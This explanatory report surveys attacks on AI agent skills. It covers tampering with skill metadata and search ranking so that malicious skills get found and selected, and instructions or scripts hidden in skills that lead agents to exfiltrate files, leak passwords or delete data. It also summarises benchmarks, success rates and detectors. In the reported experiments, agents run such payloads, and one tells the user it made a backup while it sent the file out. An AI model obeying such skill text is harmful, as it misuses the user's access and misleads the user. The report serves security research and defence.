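# Backdoors and Supply-Chain Attacks Through Shared Agent Skills and Their Metadata

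## What agent skills are and where an attacker can enter

Agent skills are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task, such as filling in a PDF form or summarising a spreadsheet. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out, using tools to run commands, read and write files, and connect to outside services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI Codex.

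Anyone can write a skill and share it on a public registry, a site where people publish, search for and install skills. This makes supply-chain attacks possible, in which an attacker reaches victims through something they install from a third party. A malicious publisher can word a skill so that agents choose it, or write instructions that the agent will follow. The publisher can also build in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that stays dormant until some input or condition (the trigger) appears. An attack's payload is the harmful action it carries out, such as sending a user's passwords to an outside server.

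### The parts of a skill

The Agent Skills *Specification*, the open definition of the format, requires only one file in a skill's folder, a text file named SKILL.md. The file starts with a metadata header of field names and values, followed by instructions in ordinary prose. The only required header fields are a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. Scripts, reference documents and templates can go in their own folders beside SKILL.md.

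An invented skill for summarising spreadsheets might look like this:

```
spreadsheet-summary/
├── SKILL.md
├── references/budgets.md
└── scripts/summarise.py
```

Its SKILL.md could be very short:

```
---
name: spreadsheet-summary
description: Summarises spreadsheets, with column totals and
  missing values. Use when the user provides a spreadsheet
  and asks what is in it.
---
Run scripts/summarise.py on the user's file and describe the
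result in one paragraph. If the file is a budget, read
references/budgets.md first.
```

### Staged loading

A language model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context window, and an agent may have dozens of skills installed. Agents therefore load each skill in stages, which Anthropic's developer documentation describes for Claude. At startup, the agent copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the user's first message, using about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent opens SKILL.md and loads the whole body into the context window. Reference files and scripts stay on disk until the agent needs them.

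Suppose a user with the spreadsheet skill installed gives the agent a file of sales figures and asks what is in it. Until then, the agent has seen only two header fields from the skill. It now reads the instructions in SKILL.md and runs summarise.py. It doesn't open budgets.md, because the file is not a budget. Nor does it see the code of summarise.py, because when Claude runs a bundled script, only the output enters the context window. An agent could read the script like any other file, but nothing in the ordinary sequence requires this, so it acts on the output of a program it has never read.

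Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run a command even earlier. A skill's body can include a command, which Claude Code runs and replaces with its output before the text reaches the model. Anthropic disables this feature for skills that sync from a user's claude.ai account into an ordinary session on the user's own machine, but leaves it on by default for skills the user puts in the local skills folder.

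Li and colleagues write the agent's choice as a function r(q, mᵢ), where q is the user's request and mᵢ = (nameᵢ, descᵢ) is the metadata of skill i. The value of r is 1 if the agent judges that the skill applies to the request and 0 if it does not, and the agent opens the bodies of the skills for which r is 1. The language model makes this judgement by reading the description, not by applying a formula. The skill's author writes all of mᵢ, and no mechanism checks that the body keeps to the purpose in the description. Li and colleagues conclude that the author controls both operands of the decision, which is slightly overstated because q comes from the user.

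### From publication to execution

Between an author's disk and a stranger's machine a skill passes several readers, and they read different parts of it.

A skill is first published to a registry. ClawHub, the public registry for the agent OpenClaw, accepts uploads from anyone whose GitHub account is at least one week old, according to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. The registry's software reads the skill's header and stores the files as a numbered version. That version is immutable, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, so an author has to publish a new version to change a skill. Li and colleagues write that the major registries require no security review before publication. However, ClawHub runs automated security checks on published skills and shows the results on each skill's page. It added two of these checks after researchers reported malicious campaigns in February 2026, according to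 Unit 42, the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks.

In discovery, a search system ranks skills for a task and returns a short list. Registries have grown too large for agents to do without this step. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites crawls that found 15,082 skills on one registry in December 2025 and 73,193 on the same registry a month later, though some of the increase may come from differences between the crawls. By March 2026, another study had counted 238,180 unique skills across three distribution platforms and GitHub. At 100 tokens of metadata each, those skills would take up about 24 million tokens, far more than an agent's system prompt could hold.

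ClawHub is smaller, with 5,705 skills on 7 February 2026 according to *Awesome OpenClaw Skills*, a curated list that excludes 1,177 of them as possible spam and 492 as duplicates or near-duplicates. An undated notice on Product Hunt's *ClawHub* page gives more than 52,700 "tools", but that figure includes both skills and plugins, another kind of extension, so it cannot be used to measure growth.

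ClawHub searches its skills by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The ranking also uses stars and download counts. A publisher's wording and a skill's apparent popularity therefore affect the skill's ranking before any agent reads its instructions.

During selection, the agent picks one skill from the short list. On ClawHub, a person often makes the first choice and can read all of SKILL.md on the listing page before installing the skill. Many people may not read it, since *Awesome OpenClaw Skills* suggests pasting a skill's link into the assistant's chat and letting the assistant set it up. After installation, the agent chooses among the installed skills at every request, based on their names and descriptions.

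As in the spreadsheet example, the agent then reads the body and any reference files it needs, and the computer runs the scripts. A script runs unreviewed unless the user or one of the registry's checks examined it beforehand.

### Why a skill acts with the user's authority

A skill has no account or permissions of its own. Installing one means copying a folder to a place where the agent looks. The skill then works inside the agent's session, with the files, network access and credentials the agent already has. According to Pandey and colleagues, installation gives the skill authority to direct the agent, but no privilege that the session did not already hold. A malicious skill turns the agent into what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that someone else induces it to misuse.

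A skill's author can use the `allowed-tools` header field to list tools the skill uses. The Agent Skills specification defines these as tools "that are pre-approved to run", so an agent that honours the field runs them without asking for confirmation. Despite its name, the field leaves every other tool available. Pandey and colleagues point out that nothing checks the author's list against the contents of the folder. Li and colleagues found in the documentation that Claude Code applies the field, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

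The harm a skill can do with its borrowed authority depends on where the agent runs. Through Anthropic's programming interface, a skill runs in a container with no network access and cannot install more software. In Claude Code, the same skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, describes OpenClaw skills as third-party code running in an environment with real system access, and says that an agent without a sandbox (an isolated space for running programs) exposes practically the whole machine.

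The user's approval also covers more than it appears to. The user reads and approves what a skill declares it will do, but the skill gains access to everything the agent can do, in this session and all later ones. Li and colleagues call this mismatch a consent gap. The approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its contents, so a changed skill keeps the trust the user gave to the earlier one. ClawHub's immutable versions reduce this risk a little, since a new version reaches an installed copy only through an update, but a single command updates every skill in the user's workspace.

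Anthropic strongly recommends that users stick to skills they wrote themselves or obtained from Anthropic, and that they audit any others file by file. It summarizes this advice as "Treat like installing software". On its *Skills* page, OpenClaw likewise tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them.

### How a skill differs from a software package

The scripts in a skill are programs, and an attacker can hide in them whatever can be hidden in any other program. A computer executes these scripts as written, but a language model interprets the body of SKILL.md, and Li and colleagues note that models respond differently to identical attacks through a skill. An inspector can therefore read every word of the text without knowing everything it will lead an agent to do across all the requests users might make.

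Skills also do not separate instructions from data. Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and they solved it by sending the query and the user's input through separate channels, so that the database could not mistake the input for part of the query. Prompt injection is text that an attacker puts into material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction, usually a command hidden in a web page or an email. A malicious skill is an unusual case of prompt injection because the agent is supposed to follow the body of SKILL.md. The attacker does not have to pass data off as an instruction, so a defence that looks for commands where only data belongs has little to detect.

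A skill's description becomes part of the system prompt, whereas the description of an ordinary code library is a label for people to read. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that models treat tool descriptions as trusted context under the Model Context Protocol, an older standard for connecting models to outside services. A crafted description can therefore steer the model, an attack that the paper says has no analogue in traditional software. Skill descriptions reach the model by a similar path.

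ChatGPT plugins, an earlier kind of extension that OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024, avoided much of this. They ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations in a formal list, and had to pass a review. They were also laborious to write, and few developers adopted them. Skills are easier to write but have weaker safeguards.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The basic attacker is a publisher who can upload a skill with any header, body and scripts, and can release a new version after users have installed the first. The attacker cannot change the language model, control the registry's software or edit other people's skills. Li and colleagues add that the attacker cannot force anyone to install a particular skill or reach the user's machine except through the skill. The attack therefore works only if the skill is found and chosen. The ClawHavoc campaign, which targeted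 a public registry in February 2026, showed that an attacker with these limited powers can still pose a threat.

Li and colleagues also let their attacker inflate download counts and ratings, control a web address from which a skill fetches material, or register packages in the public code libraries that a skill's scripts use. The attacker may even steal an honest publisher's account and so reach all of that publisher's users. This last power breaks the rule about other people's skills, so a result that depends on it is weak evidence of what an ordinary newcomer to the registry could do.

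Attackers can also exploit skill names. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists impersonation as a risk because nobody owns skill names and anyone can call a skill "official". When two installed skills share a name, OpenClaw uses the one in the user's workspace instead of the one that came with the program, and ClawHub downloads go to the workspace by default. An attacker who cannot modify a trusted skill may therefore still be able to override it with another of the same name. OpenClaw logs a warning when this happens, and it recommends install commands that include the publisher's name.

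The main thing users lack is provenance, meaning verifiable information about who published a skill and whether it has changed since. Li and colleagues write that no registry ties publication to a verified identity.

### Three things called a metadata attack

Writers on the subject use "metadata" loosely, which hides differences in what an attacker has to do. Strictly, metadata means the header fields of SKILL.md, above all the name and description. (One optional header field is itself called `metadata` and holds extras such as a version number.) A metadata-only attack rewrites the header fields but leaves the instructions and code unchanged. It can attract more users to a skill, but if the rest of the skill is harmless, the only damage may be that an agent uses a worse tool than it could have.

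Some accounts count any change to SKILL.md as a change to metadata, as opposed to a change to the scripts. This definition includes the body, which the agent reads only after selecting the skill and then follows as instructions. An attacker can put a payload in the body without any malicious code in the folder. The attack fails if the agent never opens the file, so evidence that agents obey a poisoned body doesn't show whether they would have selected the skill.

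Registry pages also show downloads, stars, and install counts. These signals are separate from the skill itself, so editing SKILL.md does not change them. ClawHub computes its install counts from reports that users' own software sends unless users turn reporting off. False signals can raise a skill in the search results and reassure someone browsing. They do not enter the system prompt with the name and description, so they should not influence the agent's choice once a skill is installed.

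### How studies measure attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal. That goal differs between studies. In one experiment the attack succeeds when the agent selects the skill, and in another it succeeds when a file leaves the machine. Many experiments also start with the malicious skill already loaded, so their success rates don't account for whether the agent would select it. If agents selected a skill in 40% of cases and carried out its payload in half of those, the success rate in such an experiment would be 50%, but the full attack would work 20% of the time.

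A detector, or scanner, is a program or model that judges whether a skill is malicious. Its miss rate is the share of malicious skills that it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of benign skills that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every skill has a miss rate of zero. On a large registry, even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work. If 100 skills in 10,000 were malicious, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% would flag 495 benign skills, about five for every malicious one, even if it caught all 100.

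## Experiments on getting a malicious skill found and chosen through its metadata

An attacker who publishes a malicious skill needs a search system to put it on a short list and an agent to pick it from that list. Laboratory experiments show that wording alone can help with both steps. How much it helps is less clear, because the only study to test both steps together does not report how often agents would have chosen the same skill with its original wording.

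### Earlier experiments on tool descriptions

The idea of influencing an agent's choices through metadata predates skills. Agents choose among outside tools much as they choose among skills, by reading names and descriptions that the tools' developers wrote. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested small edits to these descriptions when several tools suited the same request. Models' choices shifted substantially when a description gained an assertive phrase, a claim of active maintenance or some usage examples. The paper attributes this to the protocols that connect models to tools, which do not ensure that a tool's description matches what the tool does, so the model has only the wording to go on.

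According to *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), such edits can increase a tool's usage by more than an order of magnitude. An increase that large is possible only if models chose the tool less than 10% of the time before the edit. Usage of a tool they already chose half the time could at most double.

*BiasBusters* (2025) looked for the features that predict a model's choice. The strongest was similarity in meaning between the request and the tool's description. The study also altered the metadata and measured how far the choices moved, using the total variation distance

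TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are tool i's shares of the choices before and after the change. For Google's Gemini, swapping descriptions between tools gave an average distance of 0.338, meaning that about a third of the choices went to a different tool. Corrupting both the descriptions and the parameters gave 0.450. Both averages hide a wide spread. They also measure how heavily a model relies on the text, which is a different matter from how well an attacker could steer it towards one particular tool.

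An LLM may also favour a tool because of its place in the list, so an experiment that always listed the altered tool first could not separate the effect of wording from the effect of position. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* balances the positions and fits a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing tool i is proportional to exp(β·xᵢ). The vector xᵢ holds the tool's features, including its position, and β holds their estimated weights, so the two effects are estimated separately.

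### Moving a skill up the search results

In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested skill discovery and selection separately. They used 100 skills downloaded from ClawHub, the top 20 in each of five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts). They also tested detectors by checking whether malicious text gets past a registry's vetting.

For discovery, Saha and colleagues appended 20 tokens to each SKILL.md, about 1% of the average file. A search program built this text one token at a time. At each step, a small language model proposed 50 continuations, and the program added each one to the file. It then measured the cosine similarity (how closely two embeddings point in the same direction) between the file's embedding and that of a target query such as "email". The program kept the four best partial texts and went on to the next token. An attacker needs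 only the similarity scores to do this. The researchers also tried a method that chooses tokens using the embedding model's gradients, which requires access to the model itself.

In the printed examples, the added text is at the end of the body of SKILL.md, outside the header, so the discovery experiment is not strictly a metadata-only attack. The added text is a string of loosely related words, which a person reading the listing page might well notice.

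With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86.14% of pairs, and the score rose by 16.40% on average. On two open embedding models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the same method did no better than chance, with the altered skill scoring higher in 53.47% and 44.55% of pairs. Using gradients raised those rates to 63.81% and 56.19%. The 86.14% result comes from the most favourable of the three models, but ClawHub uses that model, according to a blogger who read the registry's source code.

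A win in this test can be very small. When Saha and colleagues took text that they had optimised on the BAAI models and scored it with OpenAI's, it still won about 80% of pairs, but the average gain was only 1.3%. The ranking test is more informative. It placed each altered skill among the top 20 skills of its category and recorded how often it came near the top:

| How the text was made | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
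|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement among 20 skills | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| Optimised on OpenAI's model | 56% | 65% | 80% |
| Optimised on the larger BAAI model, scored with OpenAI's | 14% | 27% | 51% |
| Optimised on the smaller BAAI model, scored with OpenAI's | 18% | 24% | 50% |

The first row is simple arithmetic, and the paper doesn't include it. It shows that the 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, since about half of the skills would reach the top ten with no alteration at all. The top-three figure is the stronger evidence, at nearly four times the rate of random placement. The last two rows are close to chance, so an attacker who optimises on the wrong embedding model with this method gains almost nothing in rank. (Text made with gradients transferred a little better and reached the top ten in about 60% of cases.)

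The test was also easier than a real search. Each skill had about 20 competitors instead of the tens of thousands in a registry, and the target queries were category words, but a user might type a whole sentence.

### What added text is worth in ClawHub's ranking

ClawHub does not rank skills by embeddings alone. Saha and colleagues therefore repeated the discovery test with a score modelled on the registry's own:

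S(s, q) = S_lex(s, q) + S_vec(s, q) + 0.08 log(1 + downloads(s)).

Here, s is the skill and q is the query. S_lex rewards matching words, S_vec is the embedding similarity, and the last term rewards popularity. Saha and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm. The blogger oolong-tea-2026, who read the code in March 2026, reports in *SDO* that it is the natural logarithm.

On that reading, a skill with 579 downloads, the average in a random sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, gets 0.08 × ln 580 ≈ 0.51 points for popularity. If a skill's similarity to the query is 0.40 (an invented number), raising it by 16.4%, the average gain in the experiment, adds 0.066 points. This is slightly more than a skill gets from its first download, which adds 0.08 × ln 2 ≈ 0.055. A new skill would need a gain nearly eight times as large to catch up with an otherwise equal skill that has 579 downloads.

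The results fit this arithmetic. When Saha and colleagues credited the altered skill with 579 downloads, it outscored the baseline in 74.14% of cases. A real attacker would first have to get or fake those downloads. In a harder version, the altered skill started with no downloads and competed against the 50 newest skills on ClawHub. Altered skills won 94.00% of these contests at launch but only 40.00% an hour later, probably because the other skills had picked up a few downloads by then.

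The formula may no longer match the live site. OpenClaw's undated documentation page *HTTP API* describes the popularity term as "log-scaled and capped" without giving the cap. A low cap would put new skills at less of a disadvantage and make wording matter more. According to oolong-tea-2026, ClawHub computes a skill's embedding from at most 12,000 characters of its text, so words at the end of a very long SKILL.md would not affect the embedding.

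Saha and colleagues did not change the skills' names, which may affect ranking more than what they did change. In the code that oolong-tea-2026 describes, a query that exactly matches a skill's slug (the short identifier in its web address) adds 1.4 points, and an exact match with the display name adds 1.1. Without a cap, a skill would need about 40 million downloads to get 1.4 points from popularity.

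*How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days* gives similar evidence from one publisher, Zhang, who published 13 video-editing skills, 12 of which ranked first for at least one search term. Skills with the search term in the slug scored above 3.0, while the others stayed below about 2.0. This is a single account without controls, and ClawHub changed its search code during the period. Zhang's skills were ordinary, and OpenClaw advises all publishers to put the words users search for in the name, summary and tags, so the registry can hardly treat well-chosen keywords as a sign of malice.

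A high search score can also influence the agent directly. In *Hijacking trust*, researchers at the security company Silverfort inflated a planted skill's download count through a flaw that ClawHub has since fixed. They then asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked the planted one and gave the high score as its reason. This was one demonstration, and a model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence of the cause, but the score was in the agent's input when it chose.

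### One sentence in the description

In their selection experiment, Saha and colleagues changed only the skill's header. They added one sentence to its description: a claim that the skill was the best for its purpose, an instruction to choose it, a claim that it was actively maintained, or an assurance that it was secure and trusted. The instruction and the maintenance claim follow the earlier work on tools.

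Each of the 100 skills had four altered versions and five realistic user requests. In each trial, an agent called Hermes received a request and two skills, the original and one altered version, and picked one. This gave 2,000 trials for each of four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B. On average, the agent picked the altered skill in 77.6% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from an agent with no preference.

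Every model favoured the altered skills, and Gemma and Qwen chose them more than 80% of the time. Boasts and instructions worked best. Claims about maintenance and security had a smaller effect, but models still chose skills with those claims more often than chance.

The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is less certain. Saha and colleagues write that the two skills in a pair differed only in the added sentence, but in their printed examples the altered skill's name also ends in "-pro", which a model could take as a sign of a better product. They do not mention shuffling the order of the two skills, and their sample trial lists the altered one first. They also did not test a neutral extra sentence, which would have shown whether a longer description wins regardless of its content.

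The 77.6% selection rate comes from choices between two otherwise identical skills, where wording should matter most because the agent has nothing else to go by. Skills on a real short list differ in what they do, and nobody tested the altered descriptions on the lists that the discovery experiment produced. The selection rate therefore can't be multiplied by the 80% discovery rate to conclude that the whole attack works 62% of the time.

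### Attacking discovery and selection together

*MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested in one run whether a malicious skill reaches the short list and whether the agent then selects it. The attacker downloads an existing skill from a public registry, replaces its metadata and uploads it as a new skill, using only the powers of an ordinary publisher. An attack succeeds only if the skill passes both steps.

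In this study, an attack therefore succeeds when the agent chooses the skill. Wen and colleagues place any harm after selection outside their scope and ran no harmful payloads, so their success rates don't show whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction in the skill.

The attack program, MetaCascade, first collects different ways to describe the same skill. A language model reads the skill's whole folder and records its function, inputs, outputs and limits. The model then writes eight versions of the skill that do the same job but differ in organisation and emphasis. A check then rejects any version that adds or drops a function.

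The program splits these eight versions at random into two groups of four. It uses the first group to write candidate metadata: two drafts by a language model and a plainer third that it assembles without one. The second group supplies the rivals in trial competitions. In each trial, a model sees a task and five sets of metadata in shuffled order, one candidate and the four rivals, and picks the skill that suits the task best. Each candidate faces four tasks three times each. Its score is the share of these 12 trials that it wins:

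U(m) = (1 / (L·|T|)) Σₜ Σₗ zₗ(t, m),

where m is the candidate, T the set of four tasks, L = 3 the number of repeats, and zₗ(t, m) is 1 if the model picks m in repeat l of task t and 0 otherwise. Random picking would give a score of about 0.2.

When a candidate loses, a language model compares it with the winner and infers what the loser's description left out, such as a type of output the task required. Another step rewrites the metadata to include it. The program keeps every candidate in an archive, retests them all each round and improves the best one, so a bad rewrite does no lasting damage. It stops after three rounds, or earlier if the best score reaches 0.8, which takes 10 wins out of 12.

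MetaCascade's rewriting rules allow only claims that the original skill supports, whereas some of the boasts in the experiment by Saha and colleagues were false. Its output is closer to thorough, accurate advertising, and it is an attack because of who publishes the copy and why. A registry that checked whether descriptions were true would have no reason to reject it.

A registry might catch some malicious metadata by enforcing the length limits in the Agent Skills specification, which allows 1,088 characters for the name and description combined, with at most 64 for the name. Wen and colleagues allow up to 1,290 characters combined, and one of their quality checks accepts names of up to 90 characters. The paper does not report how many of their results exceed the specification's limits, or how well shorter ones perform.

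### How often agents chose the altered skills

Wen and colleagues ran the tests on ClawHub and three research collections, SkillRet, SkillCenter and SRA-Bench, which together hold 102,368 skills. They sampled 1,540 skills to attack and generated 7,690 test tasks for them, separate from the tasks used in the trial competitions. For each test task, a search system ranked the skills by embedding similarity and gave the agent the top five with their ranks and scores. The agents were Hermes and OpenClaw, both running on GPT-5.4.

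Without defences, the agents chose the altered skill in 74.24% of tasks on average. The rate for individual repositories ranged from 66.87% on ClawHub, the only live marketplace among the four, to 78.33%. For comparison, Wen and colleagues combined Saha and colleagues' discovery text and description sentences into one attack, called Semantic+, which succeeded in about 37% of tasks.

Most of the gap in success rate between MetaCascade and Semantic+ came from selection. MetaCascade put its skill in the top five in 92.78% of tasks, and Semantic+ did so in 90.11%. Dividing the success rates by these figures shows that agents chose a listed MetaCascade skill about 80% of the time and a listed Semantic+ skill about 41%, compared with 20% for random choice from a list of five. Semantic+ added four sentences to each description, one of each kind that Saha and colleagues had tested separately. These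 additions thus kept some of their effect on a longer list, but far less than the 77.6% for single sentences in paired choices might suggest. However, Wen and colleagues built this version of a competing method themselves, and its original developers might have got better results with it.

The ablations, in which Wen and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, support the same reading:

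| Version of MetaCascade | Ranked first in search | Chosen by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 49.75% | 74.24% |
| Without feedback from competitions | 48.99% | 50.00% |
| Without the eight varied versions | 36.18% | 59.76% |

Removing the feedback hardly changed the skill's search ranking but lowered the success rate by 24 points. Removing the varied versions hurt the search ranking most. The success rate started between 46% and 52%, depending on the repository, and reached 77% to 81% after seven rounds of feedback, with most of the gain in the first three.

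The attack also worked on systems it had not been optimised for. Wen and colleagues kept the same metadata but replaced GPT-5.4 with four other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and success ranged from 60.00% to 86.06%. They also tried three other embedding models for the search. The share of tasks in which the altered skill ranked first differed by up to 22 points between them, but average success differed by less than 7 points. Being on the short list seems to matter more than ranking first, at least when the agent reads all five descriptions.

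The attack also takes little compute. Preparing the metadata for one skill took about 33 calls and 121,000 tokens with GPT-5.4-nano, a small language model.

These rates would not apply directly to ClawHub's own search. The test ranked skills by embedding similarity, so it left out download counts, which put a new skill at a disadvantage, and bonuses for matching names, which could help it. It also did not include a person checking the listing before installation.

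### The missing comparison with an unaltered copy

Wen and colleagues do not report how often agents choose an unaltered copy of the same skill. This is the most serious gap in the study, because agents would have chosen the skill for some of the test tasks even with its old metadata. A program generated those tasks from the original skills and accepted a task only if the skill it came from was the main way of doing it.

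How often an unaltered copy would have been chosen depends on whether the original skill stayed in the repository next to the altered one, which the paper leaves unclear. If it did, the unaltered copy would have competed with an identical skill and could hardly have been chosen much more than half the time. If the altered skill replaced the original, an unaltered copy might have been chosen considerably more often.

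Other figures in the paper give only a rough idea of how often agents would choose an untouched copy. Two of the rival attacks, DDIPE and SkillJect, aim to cause harm after an agent loads a skill and make no special effort to get it selected. Agents chose those skills in 25% to 30% of tasks. However, both attacks rewrite SKILL.md, which may have made the skills harder to find. SkillJect's skills came first in the search results in only about 5% of tasks, so an untouched copy could easily have done better.

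The ablation without feedback gives the safest estimate of what the optimisation adds, because it holds the skills and tasks constant. Success rose from 50.00% to 74.24% when the competitions were included. However, this measures the value of only one part of the method. It doesn't show how new metadata compares with a plain copy, which an attacker would want to know before deciding whether to write new metadata at all.

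### Reranking and detection as defences

Wen and colleagues also tested the attack against four defences, one at a time. SkillRouter and SkillResolve rerank the search results before the agent sees them. SkillRouter uses a small model that reads each skill's full text, while SkillResolve groups skills with the same capability and estimates which is most useful for the request. SkillScan and SkillSieve are detectors that inspect a skill's whole folder. SkillScan looks for risks such as prompt injection and data theft, and SkillSieve passes skills through a series of checks that ends with a jury of three language models.

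The following success rates are averages over the four repositories and both agents, calculated from the paper's detailed results:

| Defence | Type | MetaCascade | Semantic+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| SkillRouter | Reranking | 66.9% | 19.1% |
| SkillResolve | Reranking | 64.3% | 24.2% |
| SkillSieve | Detection | 67.5% | 25.4% |
| SkillScan | Detection | 54.7% | 21.6% |

MetaCascade's success rate averaged 63.33% under the four defences. Reranking lowered the attack's success rate by only 7 to 10 points, which is unsurprising because a reranker promotes skills that fit the request, and the attack works by describing such a fit in detail. Semantic+'s success rate fell much more, by almost half under SkillRouter.

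SkillScan had the largest effect on MetaCascade, cutting the attack's success rate from about 68% to 38% on ClawHub but only from 77% to 67% on SRA-Bench. It is unclear what the detector reacted to. The altered skills kept the original instructions and code, and their descriptions were supposed to be accurate, so there was no payload to find. SkillScan may have flagged something in the new wording, or it may have flagged features that the original skills already had, such as scripts that connect to the network. If it flagged existing features, part of the apparent protection would be false alarms, and the detector would block honest skills at a similar rate. The rate at which it flagged the original skills would show which explanation is right, but Wen and colleagues do not report it.

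## Experiments on whether agents obey malicious text in a skill

Once an agent has selected a malicious skill, the skill does harm only if the agent follows the malicious text in it. In laboratory experiments agents often do, but the success rates range from about 2% to 97%, depending on the model, how the attacker disguises the text and what the researchers count as success. Nearly all of these experiments load the skill in advance or set a task that calls for it, so their rates don't reflect whether an agent would have selected the skill itself.

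### The first demonstration

Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko published the first demonstration in October 2025, in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*. They took Anthropic's skill for editing PowerPoint files and added a line telling the agent to run a backup script after each edit. The script sent the presentation to an outside server. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it made the change, ran the script and told the user that it had made a backup.

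Claude Code asks for permission before it runs commands, but offers a "don't ask again" option. Editing a slide takes several Python commands, so a user who chose that option while editing had usually approved the upload too.

The same attack failed in Claude's web interface, which allowed outgoing connections only to package managers. Schmotz and colleagues then changed the instruction so that Claude's answer included a link containing a password from the last slide. Opening the link would send the password to the attacker.

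The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but the paper gives no success rate or number of trials.

### Harmful instructions in the text of a skill

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026) reported the first success rates for such attacks. Its benchmark has 202 cases built from 23 skills. Each case pairs a malicious instruction with a task for which the agent would use the skill. In 76 cases the instruction is "obvious", meaning one that no agent should ever carry out, such as deleting the user's files or encrypting them for ransom. In the other 126 it is "contextual", meaning one that could be legitimate in some workplaces, such as copying every edited file to a backup server.

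The researchers ran the cases on OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, each with its own company's models. A separate language model inspected the agent's output, files and command history, and counted an attack as successful if it found evidence that the payload had run. The warning in the last column is a security policy in the system prompt that forbids the kind of action the skill requests.

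| Model | Obvious | Contextual | Contextual, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

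These figures come from the paper's tables. Its body text gives a higher range for contextual instructions, 41% to 79%, without explaining the difference.

The middle column is hard to interpret because an agent that backs up a file as its skill requires may be doing what the user wants. Schmotz and colleagues regard a contextual case as a clear security failure only when the agent acts despite the warning. The obvious cases are unambiguous, and five of the eight models carried out more than 40% of them.

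A low attack success rate does not always mean a model recognised the attack. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, but many of the skill files were too long for its context window, so it missed both the attacks and the legitimate instructions. Haiku 4.5 completed only 65% of legitimate tasks, compared with 96% for Opus 4.5. *SkillHarm*, a later benchmark with 879 attack samples across 71 skills, found success rates of up to 86.3%. It also traced many apparent attack failures to agents that never engaged with the poisoned file.

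Single-run rates may also understate how often a patient attacker would succeed. When Schmotz and colleagues placed the same instruction on five different lines of a skill, GPT-5.2 carried out 38.9% of the obvious instructions at least once, compared with 18.3% in single runs. The two figures come from different subsets of cases and different judging models, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Changing the user's task had no significant effect, which helps an attacker who can test positions in private but cannot know what users will ask.

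### Moving the payload into a script

Agents usually run a skill's scripts without reading them, so scripts are a good place to hide a payload. *Skill-Inject* compared payloads in scripts with payloads in the text of SKILL.md. Contextual attacks succeeded in 71.8% of cases when the payload was in a script and 53.8% when it was in SKILL.md. For obvious attacks, the rates were 62.8% and 53.7%. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it first.

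*SkillJect* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of attack. Its program hides the payload in a helper script and rewrites SKILL.md so that running the script looks like a required first step. A victim agent then does a task with the poisoned skill, and another agent reads the record of its actions to see whether the script ran. If the victim ignored or refused the instruction, the program uses that feedback to rewrite SKILL.md, leaving the payload unchanged. It repeats this until the attack works or it runs out of attempts.

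Jia and colleagues took 100 skills from ClawHub, wrote a task for each and tested four kinds of harm, including data theft and unauthorised changes to files. They counted an attack as successful if the agent ran the helper script, whether or not any harm followed. In Claude Code, the success rate was 97.2% with GLM-4.7, 94.7% with MiniMax-M2.1, 83.8% with GPT-5-mini and 47.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates in OpenClaw were within about four points of these. These figures come from a later revision of the paper, which first appeared in February 2026.

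These rates are for an attacker who can watch the victim's model do the same task on which the attack is tested. The paper's transfer tests are closer to what an attacker publishing a skill on a registry could expect. When Jia and colleagues developed a skill using one task and tested it on 20 others, GLM-4.7 ran the script in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of harm. When they used skills made for GLM-4.7 unchanged on other models, the rate was 79.8% for MiniMax-M2.1, 49.8% for GPT-5-mini and 35.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

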